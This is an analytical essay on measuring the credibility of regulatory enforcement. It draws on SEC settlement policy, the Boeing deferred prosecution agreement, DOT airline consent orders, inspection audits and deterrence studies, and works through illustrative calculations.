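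Firms will pay to avoid an admission because it is costly. Suppose a firm expects to spend $50 million in all if it fights a case, and to owe private plaintiffs an extra $20 million if it settles with an admission. It would pay up to $50 million to settle without an admission, but only up to $30 million with one. If the regulator bargains hard enough to get the most the firm would pay, the violation costs the firm $50 million either way. The admission then changes who gets the money and what the public learns, but it doesn't add to deterrence.

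That changes if the law caps the penalty. With a cap of $25 million, the firm would lose $25 million by settling without an admission and $45 million by settling with one, which it would still prefer to a trial. In this case, not insisting on an admission gives up a lot of deterrence.

### Which measure says most about credibility

An analyst can measure settlements in at least three ways:

- the no-admission share, meaning cases settled without an admission divided by all cases concluded;
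- the reoffending rate, meaning the share of settling firms that commit another violation within a fixed time;
- the breach-enforcement rate, meaning the share of broken settlements for which the regulator imposes the consequence that the settlement provides for.

The no-admission share is the easiest to calculate, but it measures only whether firms admitted fault, not how much they paid. It also depends on the mix of cases, since a regulator that brings more small cases will probably obtain fewer admissions. The reoffending rate measures deterrence more directly, but it has all the problems of measuring repeat findings, including how to match violations and how long to follow each firm. A high rate shows that settlements aren't deterring firms, but it doesn't explain why.

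The breach-enforcement rate is the most informative measure of credibility. A settlement specifies the firm, its obligations and the consequence of breaking them. Once the regulator knows of a breach, its response shows directly whether a known violation leads to a sanction. The deterrence condition also applies to settlements. If a firm has promised a compliance programme that costs $30 million, and breaking the promise would revive a case worth $100 million, the firm has reason to keep its promise only if it believes there is more than a 30% chance that the regulator will discover the breach and act on it.

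This rate can swing widely on one case because breaches are few. The regulator also usually decides what counts as a breach, so a regulator that avoids confrontation can keep its rate high by never declaring any. Analysts should also count the cases in which a regulator extended a settlement or quietly accepted late compliance.

### The SEC's "no admit, no deny" policy

In 1972 the SEC adopted a policy of refusing to settle with defendants who denied the allegations, because it did not want to appear to be punishing people for things that had never happened. Since most defendants did not admit the allegations either, the practice became known as "no admit, no deny".

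The best-known test of settling without an admission of fault involved Citigroup. The SEC had accused the bank of selling investors a portfolio of mortgage-linked assets without telling them that it had helped choose the assets and had bet against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the accusation. In November 2011 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to approve the settlement. He reasoned that without proven or admitted facts he could not judge whether it was fair or in the public interest. Investors had lost more than $700 million, and the lack of an admission would make it harder for them to recover their losses in private lawsuits.

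A federal appeals court overturned Judge Rakoff's rejection of the settlement in 2014. It held that a judge should check that such a settlement is lawful, clear and free of collusion, but may not require the SEC to establish that its allegations are true. Rakoff then approved the deal. The ruling left the SEC to decide whether to require admissions, and the agency still cites it to explain that parties settle after weighing the offer against the chance of doing better or worse at trial and the cost of going to trial.

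By then the SEC had changed its practice voluntarily. In 2013 it began to seek admissions in selected cases. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026), these included cases where the conduct posed a significant risk to investors or the market, where an admission would help investors decide whether to deal with someone in future, or where a plain statement of the facts would send the market an important message.

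In 2026 the SEC wrote that for the most part it does not require admissions of fault in settlements, but it gave no count. It cited Winship and Robbennolt's *Admissions of Guilt in Civil Enforcement* (2018) on how settlement practices differ between federal regulators. Those differences are a reason not to compare one agency's no-admission share with another's. Even within SEC cases, an analyst would have to decide how to count a defendant who settles without an admission but pleads guilty in a parallel criminal case, since the plea puts the facts on record although the SEC did not obtain an admission.

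In May 2026, the SEC abolished its ban on denials, so firms that settle can now publicly deny wrongdoing. The agency will not enforce the promises not to do so in its older settlements, but it can still negotiate for admissions. Critics had long argued that the ban violated free speech, although two federal appeals courts had upheld it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the rescinded ban, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*.

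The SEC argued that denials by settling defendants probably do little harm, because most federal agencies do not ban them and settle "without noticeable consequence". The SEC inferred this from common practice and did not compare outcomes. It also argued that social media had blurred the line between public and private statements, and that dropping its ban would allow it to settle with defendants who refuse to give up the right to deny the allegations.

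If a defendant broke the promise not to deny the SEC's allegations, the agency's only remedy was to ask for the case to be reopened. The SEC knew of no instance in more than 50 years in which it had done so. It explained that allegations become harder to prove the longer a defendant waits before denying them, because memories fade and evidence disappears.

This does not establish a breach-enforcement rate of zero, because nobody knows how many defendants broke the promise. A ban on denials is also minor compared with an order to stop defrauding investors, and the SEC may have enforced other terms more firmly. But the explanation applies to any settlement that a regulator can enforce only by threatening to revive an old case. That threat weakens every year, and the firm knows it. A regulator can avoid this problem by holding back part of the penalty, as DOT does, or by obtaining an admission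 that it can use later.

After the change, analysts can no longer assume that a firm that settles without admitting fault will stay silent about the allegations. The National Law Review suggests that a public company could now settle and say it did so only to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation, which might help it defend against private lawsuits. Analysts therefore need separate data series for settlements before and after May 2026, and the later series should distinguish firms that deny the allegations from those that stay silent.

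The mix of cases is also changing. Hodgkins, a lawyer at the law firm Covington, argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC's decision to prioritise fraud over technical violations has drastically reduced enforcement activity. If he is right, the share of cases with admissions could rise simply because the SEC has stopped bringing the minor cases that rarely produced them.

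### What prosecutors knew about their own agreements

GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) identified 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Department of Justice had negotiated since 1993. These agreements had become a major part of corporate enforcement. From fiscal year 2004 to 2009, the department's Criminal Division entered into 44 agreements and brought 38 corporate prosecutions. The U.S. Attorneys, who are the local federal prosecutors, relied on agreements far less, with 94 agreements and 1,659 prosecutions.

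The department did not have a reliable list of these agreements. When a congressional committee asked for every agreement since January 2003, the department supplied 76, but GAO later found 99 for the same period. A reoffending rate calculated from the department's list would have left out nearly a quarter of the agreements. The department began tracking them centrally in 2009, after GAO asked for the data.

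The department also had no measure of whether the agreements worked. One of its sections counted the agreements it started, which measured activity. GAO proposed measuring whether companies reoffended and whether they met the terms of their agreements. To measure whether companies met the terms, the department could report the percentage of companies that complied, the percentage it prosecuted for a violation, and the percentage of agreements it extended because the company had not yet complied.

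Officials and companies raised sensible objections to counting repeat offences. They questioned whether bribing a foreign official should count as a repeat for a company that had earlier settled a commodities case, and whether one rogue employee should count against a multinational that had forbidden the conduct. Department officials added that they had neither the staff nor the mandate to watch a company for years after its agreement ended, and that many other things could explain a later offence. A fixed follow-up period and a published rule for what counts as a repeat would address most of these objections, but would not establish why a company offended again.

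GAO knew of at least two companies that committed further crimes after completing an agreement. The department prosecuted one and gave the other a second agreement, partly because the unit responsible had been sold. GAO also knew of at least one company that the department prosecuted for breaking an agreement still in force, and two whose agreements it extended. If the extensions count as breaches, the enforcement rate is one in three. This appears to be the right way to calculate the rate, but there are too few cases for the result to mean much.

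Few companies were prosecuted for violating their agreements, and a senior department official took this as a sign that the agreements had helped companies to reform. That may be so, but prosecutions would be just as rare if companies often broke their agreements and prosecutors chose to overlook it. Judges were in no position to tell which explanation was right. Of 12 judges who had handled deferred prosecution agreements, nine had held no hearing on the terms. Ten had dismissed the charges after the department or a monitor told them the company had complied, and did not report checking for themselves.

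The department accepted GAO's recommendation to develop measures. Its first annual report, in December 2010, counted the agreements that ended successfully and unsuccessfully during the fiscal year, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Those counts are a good start, but to measure credibility, the department would also have to report what it did about the unsuccessful agreements.

GAO did not calculate the share of agreements in which the company did not admit fault. Its summary of terms for 57 of the agreements covers their length, payments, compliance programmes, monitors and restitution, but not whether the company admitted the offence. Payments ranged from $30,000 to $615 million, and 12 agreements required none.

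### Boeing's confession

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement together with the charge. Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had deceived regulators about a flight-control system later implicated in two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing admitted to the conspiracy in the agreement, so this would have ranked among the stronger settlements in a measure based on the share that lack an admission. The department later declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, and a second agreement followed.

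Boeing's admission had consequences. In October 2022, the court ruled that relatives of people who died were legally crime victims, directly harmed by the conspiracy Boeing had admitted to, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. But the admission, made in an agreement, was not a conviction, and three months later Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing on the same charge.

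In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of a 737 in flight, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing now faced prosecution for the original offence and for any other federal crime the department knew about. In July the two sides agreed on a guilty plea, but the court rejected the terms in December and later set a trial date.

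The trial never took place. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked the court to drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and internal safety and quality measures. The agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and did not require an independent monitor.

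Judge Reed O'Connor thought the deal failed to hold Boeing accountable, but he granted the request in November 2025 because he concluded that the law did not allow him to refuse. The department had argued that a trial would be risky. O'Connor called this argument "unserious", according to The Texas Lawbook, because the government had a confession to every element of the charge, signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. In March 2026 an appeals court rejected the families' attempt to revive the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

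An analyst should record the declared breach, the threatened consequence and the actual outcome in separate fields, because whether Boeing was sanctioned depends on the definition used. On a strict definition, Boeing broke its settlement and did not suffer the stated consequence, a criminal prosecution carried through to a verdict or plea. A looser definition would count the $1.1 billion as a sanction, but some of that is spending on Boeing's own safety and quality, which a well-run manufacturer might have needed anyway.

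Boeing avoids prosecution under the new agreement only as long as it complies, according to ch-aviation, so the agreement also depends on a threat that the department had just declined to carry out. Other companies could reasonably infer that breaking a deferred prosecution agreement leads to another negotiation. One case is limited evidence for that, especially since the department declared the breach under one administration and dropped the charge under the next. But the case shows that an admission adds little to the credibility of the threat if prosecutors are unwilling to use the admission.

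### The disappearing airline orders

DOT's consumer protection office settles almost every case it pursues. From 2008 to 2019 it negotiated 380 consent orders, while an administrative law judge decided only two cases. Settlements made up 99.5% of the total, so their share had almost no room to rise, even though GAO found that enforcement changed a great deal over those years.

| | 2008 | 2012 | 2018 | 2019 |
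|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 108 | 320 | 294 | 165 |
| Consent orders | 20 | 62 | 17 | 8 |
| Orders per 100 investigations | 19 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| Total penalties | $1.2 million | $4.1 million | $1.8 million | $2.5 million |
| Average penalty per order | $58,000 | $67,000 | $108,000 | $308,000 |

The number of orders fell by 87% between 2012 and 2019. Starting from the 2012 peak exaggerates the decline, because DOT had issued major new passenger protection rules in 2009 and 2011, and some people GAO interviewed thought these rules had temporarily increased orders. But orders per 100 investigations fell by about three-quarters whether one starts from 2008 or 2012.

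DOT officials said they had not changed their enforcement practices. They pointed out that the office's workload varies from year to year and that clearer rules, such as those on advertising the full price of a ticket, had helped companies comply. The pattern of the decline partly supports this, since it was steepest for small penalties and for firms such as travel agents and charter airlines. Orders against those firms fell from 28 in 2012 to 2 in 2019, while orders against large US carriers fell from 9 to 3.

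But clearer rules should also have reduced the number of investigations, and there were nearly as many in 2018 as in 2012. One possible explanation is that DOT must investigate every complaint of disability discrimination, however minor. If such complaints became a larger share of the caseload, fewer investigations would end in an order even if DOT had not become more lenient. Complaints of all kinds per passenger fell by about 20% between 2012 and 2019, far less than orders did, but the vast majority of complaints do not involve a potential violation.

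DOT may also have sent warning letters where it would once have negotiated an order. Outsiders could not check because DOT published neither the letters nor their number. *Airline Consumer Protections*, an earlier GAO report, gives figures for one year. The 287 investigations that DOT opened in 2017 had led to 58 warning letters and 13 consent orders. The same figures for every year would show whether letters had replaced orders. In 2020 GAO recommended that DOT do more to make its enforcement results public, and DOT agreed.

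GAO showed the decline clearly from the number of orders, the size of penalties and the type of violator. Like the 2009 audit, its analysis did not use the share of settlements without an admission of fault.

### Is settling worth it?

Regulators argue that settlements are faster and more certain than trials, better for victims, and the only practical choice for a small staff. The staffing argument is the strongest. In 2020, DOT's consumer office had 16 attorneys and 14 analysts and consumer specialists, who also handled complaints, guidance and inspections. They could not have taken 62 cases a year before a judge.

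The claim about compensation is also well supported at DOT. A judge could only have ordered an airline to pay a penalty to the Treasury, while a consent order can include benefits for passengers. In a 2015 order over long tarmac delays, Southwest Airlines received a total penalty of $1.6 million. Of this, $269,000 was credit for refunds and vouchers it had given passengers, $431,000 was credit towards a system for tracking aircraft on the ground, and $300,000 was payable only if it offended again. Passengers gained from this arrangement, but the guaranteed payment was only $600,000, well under half the total penalty.

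A settlement provides speed and certainty only if it lasts. The SEC can often collect money and return it to investors sooner by settling than by going to trial. But Boeing's 2021 agreement led to a declared breach, a rejected plea deal, a second agreement and an appeal that ended more than five years after the original charge.

Prosecutors also argue that convicting a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong. The usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed with the loss of thousands of jobs after it was convicted of destroying records related to Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. The risk to innocent people is a good reason to offer a company a first agreement, but a weaker reason to let it break that agreement with little penalty. Prosecutors could include a further penalty for a breach, which would threaten far fewer jobs than a conviction.

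These benefits depend on firms believing that the regulator would otherwise go to court. DOT officials said that violators agree to consent orders because the office can take them before a judge. Two decided cases in 12 years do not disprove this, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. But airlines know how few attorneys the office has. Suppose a trial would cost an airline $10 million in penalties and $1 million in legal fees. An airline that is sure DOT would sue will pay up to $11 million to settle, but one that puts the chance at 20% will pay no more than $2.2 million. DOT would settle every case either way, so the loss of credibility would appear only in the settlement amounts. A regulator with few lawyers can still keep those amounts up by taking a few strong cases to judgment, particularly against firms that have already broken a settlement.

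## Checking whether the indicators can be trusted

A fall in penalties can mean that firms are behaving better or that the regulator has stopped acting. According to the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Legislative Mandated Reports*, one of the board's programmes issued 84 penalty actions in a year, 60% fewer than the year before. The board also described a "positive reversal in compliance trends", citing a 17% fall in the number of wastewater facilities that had violations but faced no enforcement action. That number can fall because fewer facilities break the rules or because the regulator pursues more of those that do.

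### Four explanations for the same decline

When recorded violations or sanctions fall, firms may be complying better, or inspectors may be looking less often or less carefully. The regulator may also have deliberately replaced penalties with another response, as when the FAA replaced them with counselling. Another possibility is that firms no longer fear sanctions because the regulator rarely imposes them. Lost deterrence alone leads to more violations, so it can accompany a fall in recorded violations only if inspection has also weakened.

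Each explanation predicts a different combination of changes in the four indicators and in a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the regulator, such as hospital admissions, insurance claims or readings from pollution monitors.

| | Better compliance | Weaker inspection | Change of policy | Lost deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat findings | Fewer | Fewer, because inspectors miss them | Fewer if the new approach works | More |
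| Penalty ratio | Steady | Steady | Falls from a known date | Usually falls before violations rise |
| Time to close | Steady or shorter | Longer if firms wait for an inspector to verify repairs | May change from a known date | Longer, with more missed deadlines |
| Settlements without admission | Steady | Steady | May change from a known date | May rise |
| Independent measure of harm | Falls | Steady at first, may rise later | Steady, or falls if the new approach works | Rises after a delay |

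Some of these tendencies have exceptions. Better compliance should reduce the number of repeat findings, but it can raise their share. For example, if occasional violators reform and persistent ones don't, repeat findings might fall from 20 out of 100 to 18 out of 60, which would raise the repeat rate from 20% to 30%. Weaker inspection can also end deterrence, because firms eventually notice it.

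An invented regulator that oversees 1,000 firms shows how the table works in practice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Findings | 120 | 114 | 100 |
| Findings per 100 inspections | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Repeat findings | 24 (20%) | 23 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| Sanctions | 48 | 23 | 20 |
| Penalty ratio, in cases | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Findings still open 12 months after issue | 20% | 25% | 35% |
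| Sanctions settled without admission | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| Serious injuries, from hospital records | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Recorded violations fell by 17% in two years, but better compliance is an unlikely explanation because injuries rose by 30% and inspectors found more violations per visit. The drop in year 3 is explained by weaker inspection, since inspectors made a third fewer visits, but that doesn't explain why the penalty ratio halved in year 2, when the number of inspections hadn't changed.

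Suppose the regulator had announced in year 2 that it would counsel minor violators instead of fining them. The drop in the penalty ratio would then be intentional, but if counselling worked, repeat findings should not have risen in year 3. Lost deterrence fits the sequence best, because the ratio fell first, and repeat findings, delays and injuries rose most in the following year. Both explanations could be true, since the policy would explain why the regulator imposed fewer sanctions and lost deterrence would explain how firms responded.

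With fewer visits to make, inspectors may have concentrated on firms with bad records, which would raise both the findings per inspection and the repeat rate even if no firm had changed its behaviour. The rise in injuries from 50 to 65 could also be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the underlying risk had not changed. Resolving these doubts requires evidence from outside the regulator's ordinary inspections.

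### Repeating and recounting inspections

One check is to have a different team inspect the same place again. State agencies inspect American nursing homes, and federal teams repeat the full inspection at a sample of them within two months. *Nursing Home Reform* (Allen, 2007), a GAO testimony, reports that 28% of these repeat inspections in fiscal year 2006 found serious deficiencies that state inspectors had not cited. States cited 19% of homes for serious deficiencies that year. If the re-inspected homes were typical and every missed deficiency already existed when the state inspectors came, the true share of homes with serious deficiencies was between 28% and 47%, depending on how many homes were in both groups. Some deficiencies may have arisen between the two visits, which were 26 days apart on average.

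The share of homes that states cited for serious deficiencies fell from 28% in fiscal 2000 to 16% in 2004. A modest change in how carefully inspectors looked could account for much of this apparent improvement in care, because from 2002 onwards at least 21% of repeat inspections each year found serious deficiencies that the state had missed. States also differed widely in 2006, when one cited about 2% of its homes for serious deficiencies and another almost 51%. Allen took this gap as a sign of inconsistent inspection.

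GAO looked more closely at five large states where citations had dropped significantly. When federal teams repeated inspections there, they found serious deficiencies that state inspectors had missed in 18% of cases from March 2002 to December 2004, and in 11% from January 2005 to March 2007. Citations by state inspectors rose in all five states after 2004. Some of that rise may therefore reflect better inspection rather than worse care, but the evidence is thin. The two periods together had only 139 repeat inspections, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the drop from 18% to 11%.

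Another check is to recount the inspections. The law requires MSHA, the mine regulator, to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA reported completing 100% of these inspections in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and 99.71% in 2021. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 inspections from fiscal 2018 to 2021.

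The auditors reached this number in two steps. They first compared required inspections with those on record for mines whose operating status had not changed over the four years, and found 991 missing inspections. In 982 of these cases, an inspector had arrived to find the mine idle, and MSHA had counted the visit as meeting the requirement. The auditors then estimated another 598 from records that inspectors had opened as full inspections and never corrected after doing something else.

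Some wasted trips to idle mines are unavoidable because inspectors are not allowed to warn operators that they are coming. MSHA argued that these visits are attempted inspections and can replace real ones. But the auditors were right to leave them out, because an inspector can't find violations in a mine without inspecting it. The auditors had already criticised similar weaknesses at MSHA in 2011.

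The shortfall was about 2% of the 78,598 inspections the auditors analysed. It may have been larger, because they could not test the mines whose status had changed, which numbered more than 9,000. Still, a 2% error would barely affect a figure such as findings per inspection. The nursing home results suggest that how carefully inspectors look can matter far more than whether they turn up.

### Inspecting at random

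Neither check gives the true rate of violations among all firms, because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A random sample does. If inspectors visit n firms drawn by lot and find a share p in violation, the true share will lie within this range about 95% of the time:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the invented regulator also inspected 200 randomly chosen firms in year 1 and another 200 in year 3, and found violations at 30 firms in the first group and 50 in the second. The estimated violation rate rose from 15% (range 10% to 20%) to 25% (19% to 31%). If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur only about one time in 80. The number of firms in violation therefore probably rose from around 150 to around 250, while the regulator's official count of findings fell from 120 to 100.

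Targeting can't explain this result, because nobody chose which firms to inspect. Lost deterrence is the most likely explanation, but compliance could also have become more expensive, for instance because a new rule took effect. Comparing only violations of old rules would help separate the two explanations.

Two hundred random inspections would be a heavy extra burden for a regulator that made only 400 ordinary visits in year 3, but cutting the sample to 50 would widen that year's margin of error from 6 percentage points to 12. Random visits also catch fewer of the worst offenders, as Duflo and colleagues found in India, and they can easily miss rare violations. If 1% of firms have a dangerous defect, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. The results also depend on how well the inspectors do their work, so random inspection works best when a second team repeats some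 of the visits.

### Whether sanctions change behaviour

A falling penalty ratio is a warning sign only if penalties influence what firms do. That influence is hard to establish because regulators punish the worst firms most. In a simple comparison, the firms with the most fines will also have the most violations, which makes it look as if fines cause violations.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulators, using data from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector came. They estimated how a fine on any mill in a state changed the chance of a violation at each mill there, allowing for each mill's usual record and for inspectors' tendency to visit suspect mills.

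In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation at mills across the state fell by an average of 64%. In the second year it was 27% lower. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and that difference could be due to chance. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. Extra inspections reduced violations, but by much less than a fine did.

These are large effects from very little punishment. Regulators imposed 24 fines for 423 violations, a penalty ratio of about 6%, and the average fine was $48,000. The absolute gain was modest. The average regulator's mills had about two violations a year in total, so cuts of 64% and then 27% would prevent just under two violations over two years.

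The small number of fines is also the study's main weakness, since only 8 of the 23 regulators imposed any. Fines tend to follow bad periods, after which a mill might improve anyway. Shimshack and Ward found that unusual runs of violations faded within about four months, while fines arrived on average more than five months after the violation, so most of that recovery should have come before the fine. Mills might also have started to under-report pollution after a fine. If they had, the compliance they reported after fines would probably have differed between months with and without an inspector present, but there was no significant difference.

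A later study has a stronger design because the change in penalties came from outside pressure. In 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's enforcement of air pollution law and judged its penalties for high-priority violations inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties substantially, while penalties for other violations changed little. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, compared the change at Florida's plants with the change at similar plants in nearby states, which removes trends common to the region. Compliance in Florida improved by 0.15% to 43.1%, depending on the plant's previous record, and emissions of harmful pollutants fell by about 31%. Plants with the highest expected compliance costs improved most.

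The fall in emissions is important because the data counted a plant as compliant when its status was unknown, so recorded compliance depended partly on record-keeping. Florida is only one state, and something else could have changed there at the same time, but Blundell found similar results with a comparison group matched on industry and plant characteristics.

Small fines have narrower effects. California introduced a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000 for certain water pollution violations in 2000 and extended it to late reports in 2004. In *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a sudden increase in enforcement in 2008 to study how public wastewater plants responded. Violations that cost little to avoid, such as late reports, decreased. For many pollutants, though, the penalty may have been too small compared with the cost of compliance.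 The deterrence condition implies the same, since a few $3,000 penalties give a plant little reason to make a costly upgrade. These plants also answer to local politicians and voters, who may resist the higher water bills that would pay for upgrades.

The wider literature mostly supports deterrence. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement significantly reduces both emissions and violations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*, one study they discuss found that steel mills that had faced EPA enforcement in the previous two years were 32% more likely to comply than other mills. The results for fines are less consistent, and Treves and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant link between fines and compliance.

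Firms can also respond to enforcement in ways that regulators don't intend. Lira, Freguglia and colleagues (2026), in *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door*, found that labour inspections in Brazil reduced employment at the inspected workplaces by about 8% within three years, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Firms that received no penalty also shrank, but penalties made the effect larger. Inspection alone evidently worried these firms, but employing fewer people doesn't necessarily mean they followed the law more closely.

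### Reading a falling penalty ratio

This research makes a falling penalty ratio more informative, partly because it helps predict when violations would rise. If the effect of a fine more than halves by its second year, a loss of credibility should increase violations within a year or two of the last fines. A rise that begins five years later probably has another cause.

The ratio for fines alone measures deterrence better than one that also counts formal notices. At the paper mills, notices without fines made no detectable difference. A ratio that includes them can fall sharply just because a regulator sends fewer notices, as at the FAA, or hold steady while notices replace the last few fines.

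A regulator's reputation also spreads among firms, so the ratio should cover every firm that watches the same regulator. A mill in Georgia that has never paid a fine may still comply because its neighbour has paid one. But combining several states can hide that one of them has stopped issuing fines.

A small number of sanctions doesn't show that a regulator is weak, either. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, point out that a credible threat against firms that seldom violate takes few resources to maintain, because the regulator rarely has to carry it out. In their data on water pollution, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. The advantage came from how few resources the threat required, as these firms were not especially sensitive to penalties.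 A regulator could therefore move its sanctions from frequent to infrequent violators and deter more violations with no change in its overall ratio. Separate ratios for the two groups would reveal the shift.

Regulators can estimate deterrence themselves. The EPA commissioned simplified versions of the methods in these studies for people with modest training. An agency could use them to test whether counselling works as well as fines.

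### When enforcement statistics become targets

All of these methods depend on honest counts, and regulators have reasons to make their counts look impressive. In fiscal 2014 the SEC reported a record 755 enforcement actions and $4.16 billion in monetary penalties. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja 2016) examined 15 years of the agency's cases and found that core enforcement had not grown since 2002.

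The main problem was double counting. After the SEC wins or settles a case, it often starts a second proceeding against the same person over the same conduct, for example to bar them from the securities industry. In 2013 it accused a lawyer of defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened one proceeding to bar him from the industry and another to suspend him from practising before the SEC, and counted all three as separate enforcement actions.

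These follow-on proceedings grew from 23% to 34% of all actions over the study period. That change would raise the total by 17% even if the number of original cases stayed the same. Anyone who divided the total by the number of violations would have seen a rising penalty ratio at an agency whose enforcement was flat.

It is debatable how many follow-on actions to subtract from the 2014 total. Removing all 246 leaves 509, but 81 of the 246 concerned people the SEC had not already counted, mostly because a criminal court had convicted them first. Removing only the double counts leaves 590. People not already counted made up 33% of follow-on actions in 2014, up from no more than about 11% in 2009 to 2013. Velikonja thought the most likely reason was that managers had told staff to search criminal records for people to bar. Barring a convicted fraudster is worthwhile, but it adds a case with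 much less work than investigating a new fraud.

The SEC's dollar totals were inflated too. They included penalties that the agency had waived because the defendant couldn't pay, fines that went to stock exchanges, and repayments that a criminal court had already ordered.

Other agencies chose convenient definitions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations, but it counted only the investigations it had referred to them, so the result could only be 100%. The commission also measured the share of investigations it closed within 12 months. When that share declined, it decided to change the limit to 18 months, which would make its performance look better even if no investigation ended sooner.

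Velikonja blames the incentives more than the officials. Federal law lets Congress cut the budgets of agencies that miss their performance targets, and the SEC used its case counts to ask for more money. Velikonja proposes having someone outside the agency choose the measures, and perhaps standardising them across agencies. The SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, disagreed with several observations in a draft of the study, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But about a month after the draft circulated, the agency began reporting follow-on actions separately.

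In fiscal 2025 the SEC filed 456 actions, 22% fewer than the year before, while original cases fell by 30% to 303, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). The total therefore understated the drop in new enforcement. Monetary relief reached a record $17.9 billion, but $14.9 billion of it came from one old case, the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

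Enforcement fell further in fiscal 2026, to 348 actions and about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Randall (2026) reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that actions against public companies fell by 71%.

The SEC's leaders attribute the decline to a change of policy and say they don't measure success by case counts. In the agency's 2025 report, they accuse their predecessors of using resources to "run up numbers" (quoted by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Velikonja's findings lend this criticism some support, although they concern earlier years. The SEC also says that it has refocused on fraud, and that such cases often take two years or more to produce results (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). If so, the number of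 original fraud cases should recover by about fiscal 2028. A continued decline would be harder to attribute to the new priorities.

The SEC has started to publish the number of matters it closes without enforcement action, which was 1,095 in fiscal 2025. If each of the 303 original cases came from a different matter, about 22% of the matters resolved that year led to enforcement. The true share is probably lower, because one investigation can produce several cases. Several years of this data could show whether the SEC has become more lenient, but one year can't.

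### Predicting failures and detecting lost credibility

Many of the best-known warning signs come from investigations that followed a disaster, such as the explosion at Upper Big Branch or the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Investigators find repeated violations and long delays in the records, but they seldom look as closely at mines and banks that had similar records but no disaster. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often the same signs are false alarms.

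Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, of which 2% will fail badly. An indicator flags 60% of the firms that will fail and 10% of the rest.

| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 flagged firms, or 11%, will fail. To distinguish this indicator from one that flags firms at random, an investigator needs to count the flags at firms that did not fail. An investigator who studied only the 20 failures would see warning signs at 12 of them and might conclude that the failures were predictable, but an indicator that flagged 60% of all firms at random would also be expected to flag 12 of the 20.

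The indicator in the example is still useful. A flagged firm is about 12 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, so a regulator could reasonably inspect the 110 flagged firms first. It could not justify closing them all, since 98 would not have failed. Even inspecting every flagged firm would miss 8 of the 20 failures.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching additional failures. If the indicator flagged 80% of the failures, the share of flagged firms that fail would rise only from 11% to 14%. If it flagged only 2% of the other firms, the share would rise to 38%. A regulator could try to reduce false alarms by acting only when two indicators both flag a firm. If both had the accuracy in the example and their errors were unrelated, they would jointly flag about 7 of the failures and 10 of the other firms, so about 42% of flagged firms would fail. In practice the errors probably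 overlap. For example, a large firm with many inspections has more chances both to repeat a violation and to leave one open for a long time.

Detecting that a regulator has lost credibility requires evidence that firms in general have become less willing to comply. False alarms about individual firms matter less for this purpose because many of them occur every year. If the indicator normally flags 110 of 1,000 firms and then flags 200 under the same rules, something has changed, even if nobody can say which of the 200 will fail.

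Disasters are too rare to be a good test of whether deterrence has weakened. Neither a single accident nor several years without one shows whether a regulator is credible. If lost deterrence doubled the rate from one disaster every ten years to one every five, we would expect two in a decade instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Violations found in random inspections are frequent enough to show a change much sooner.

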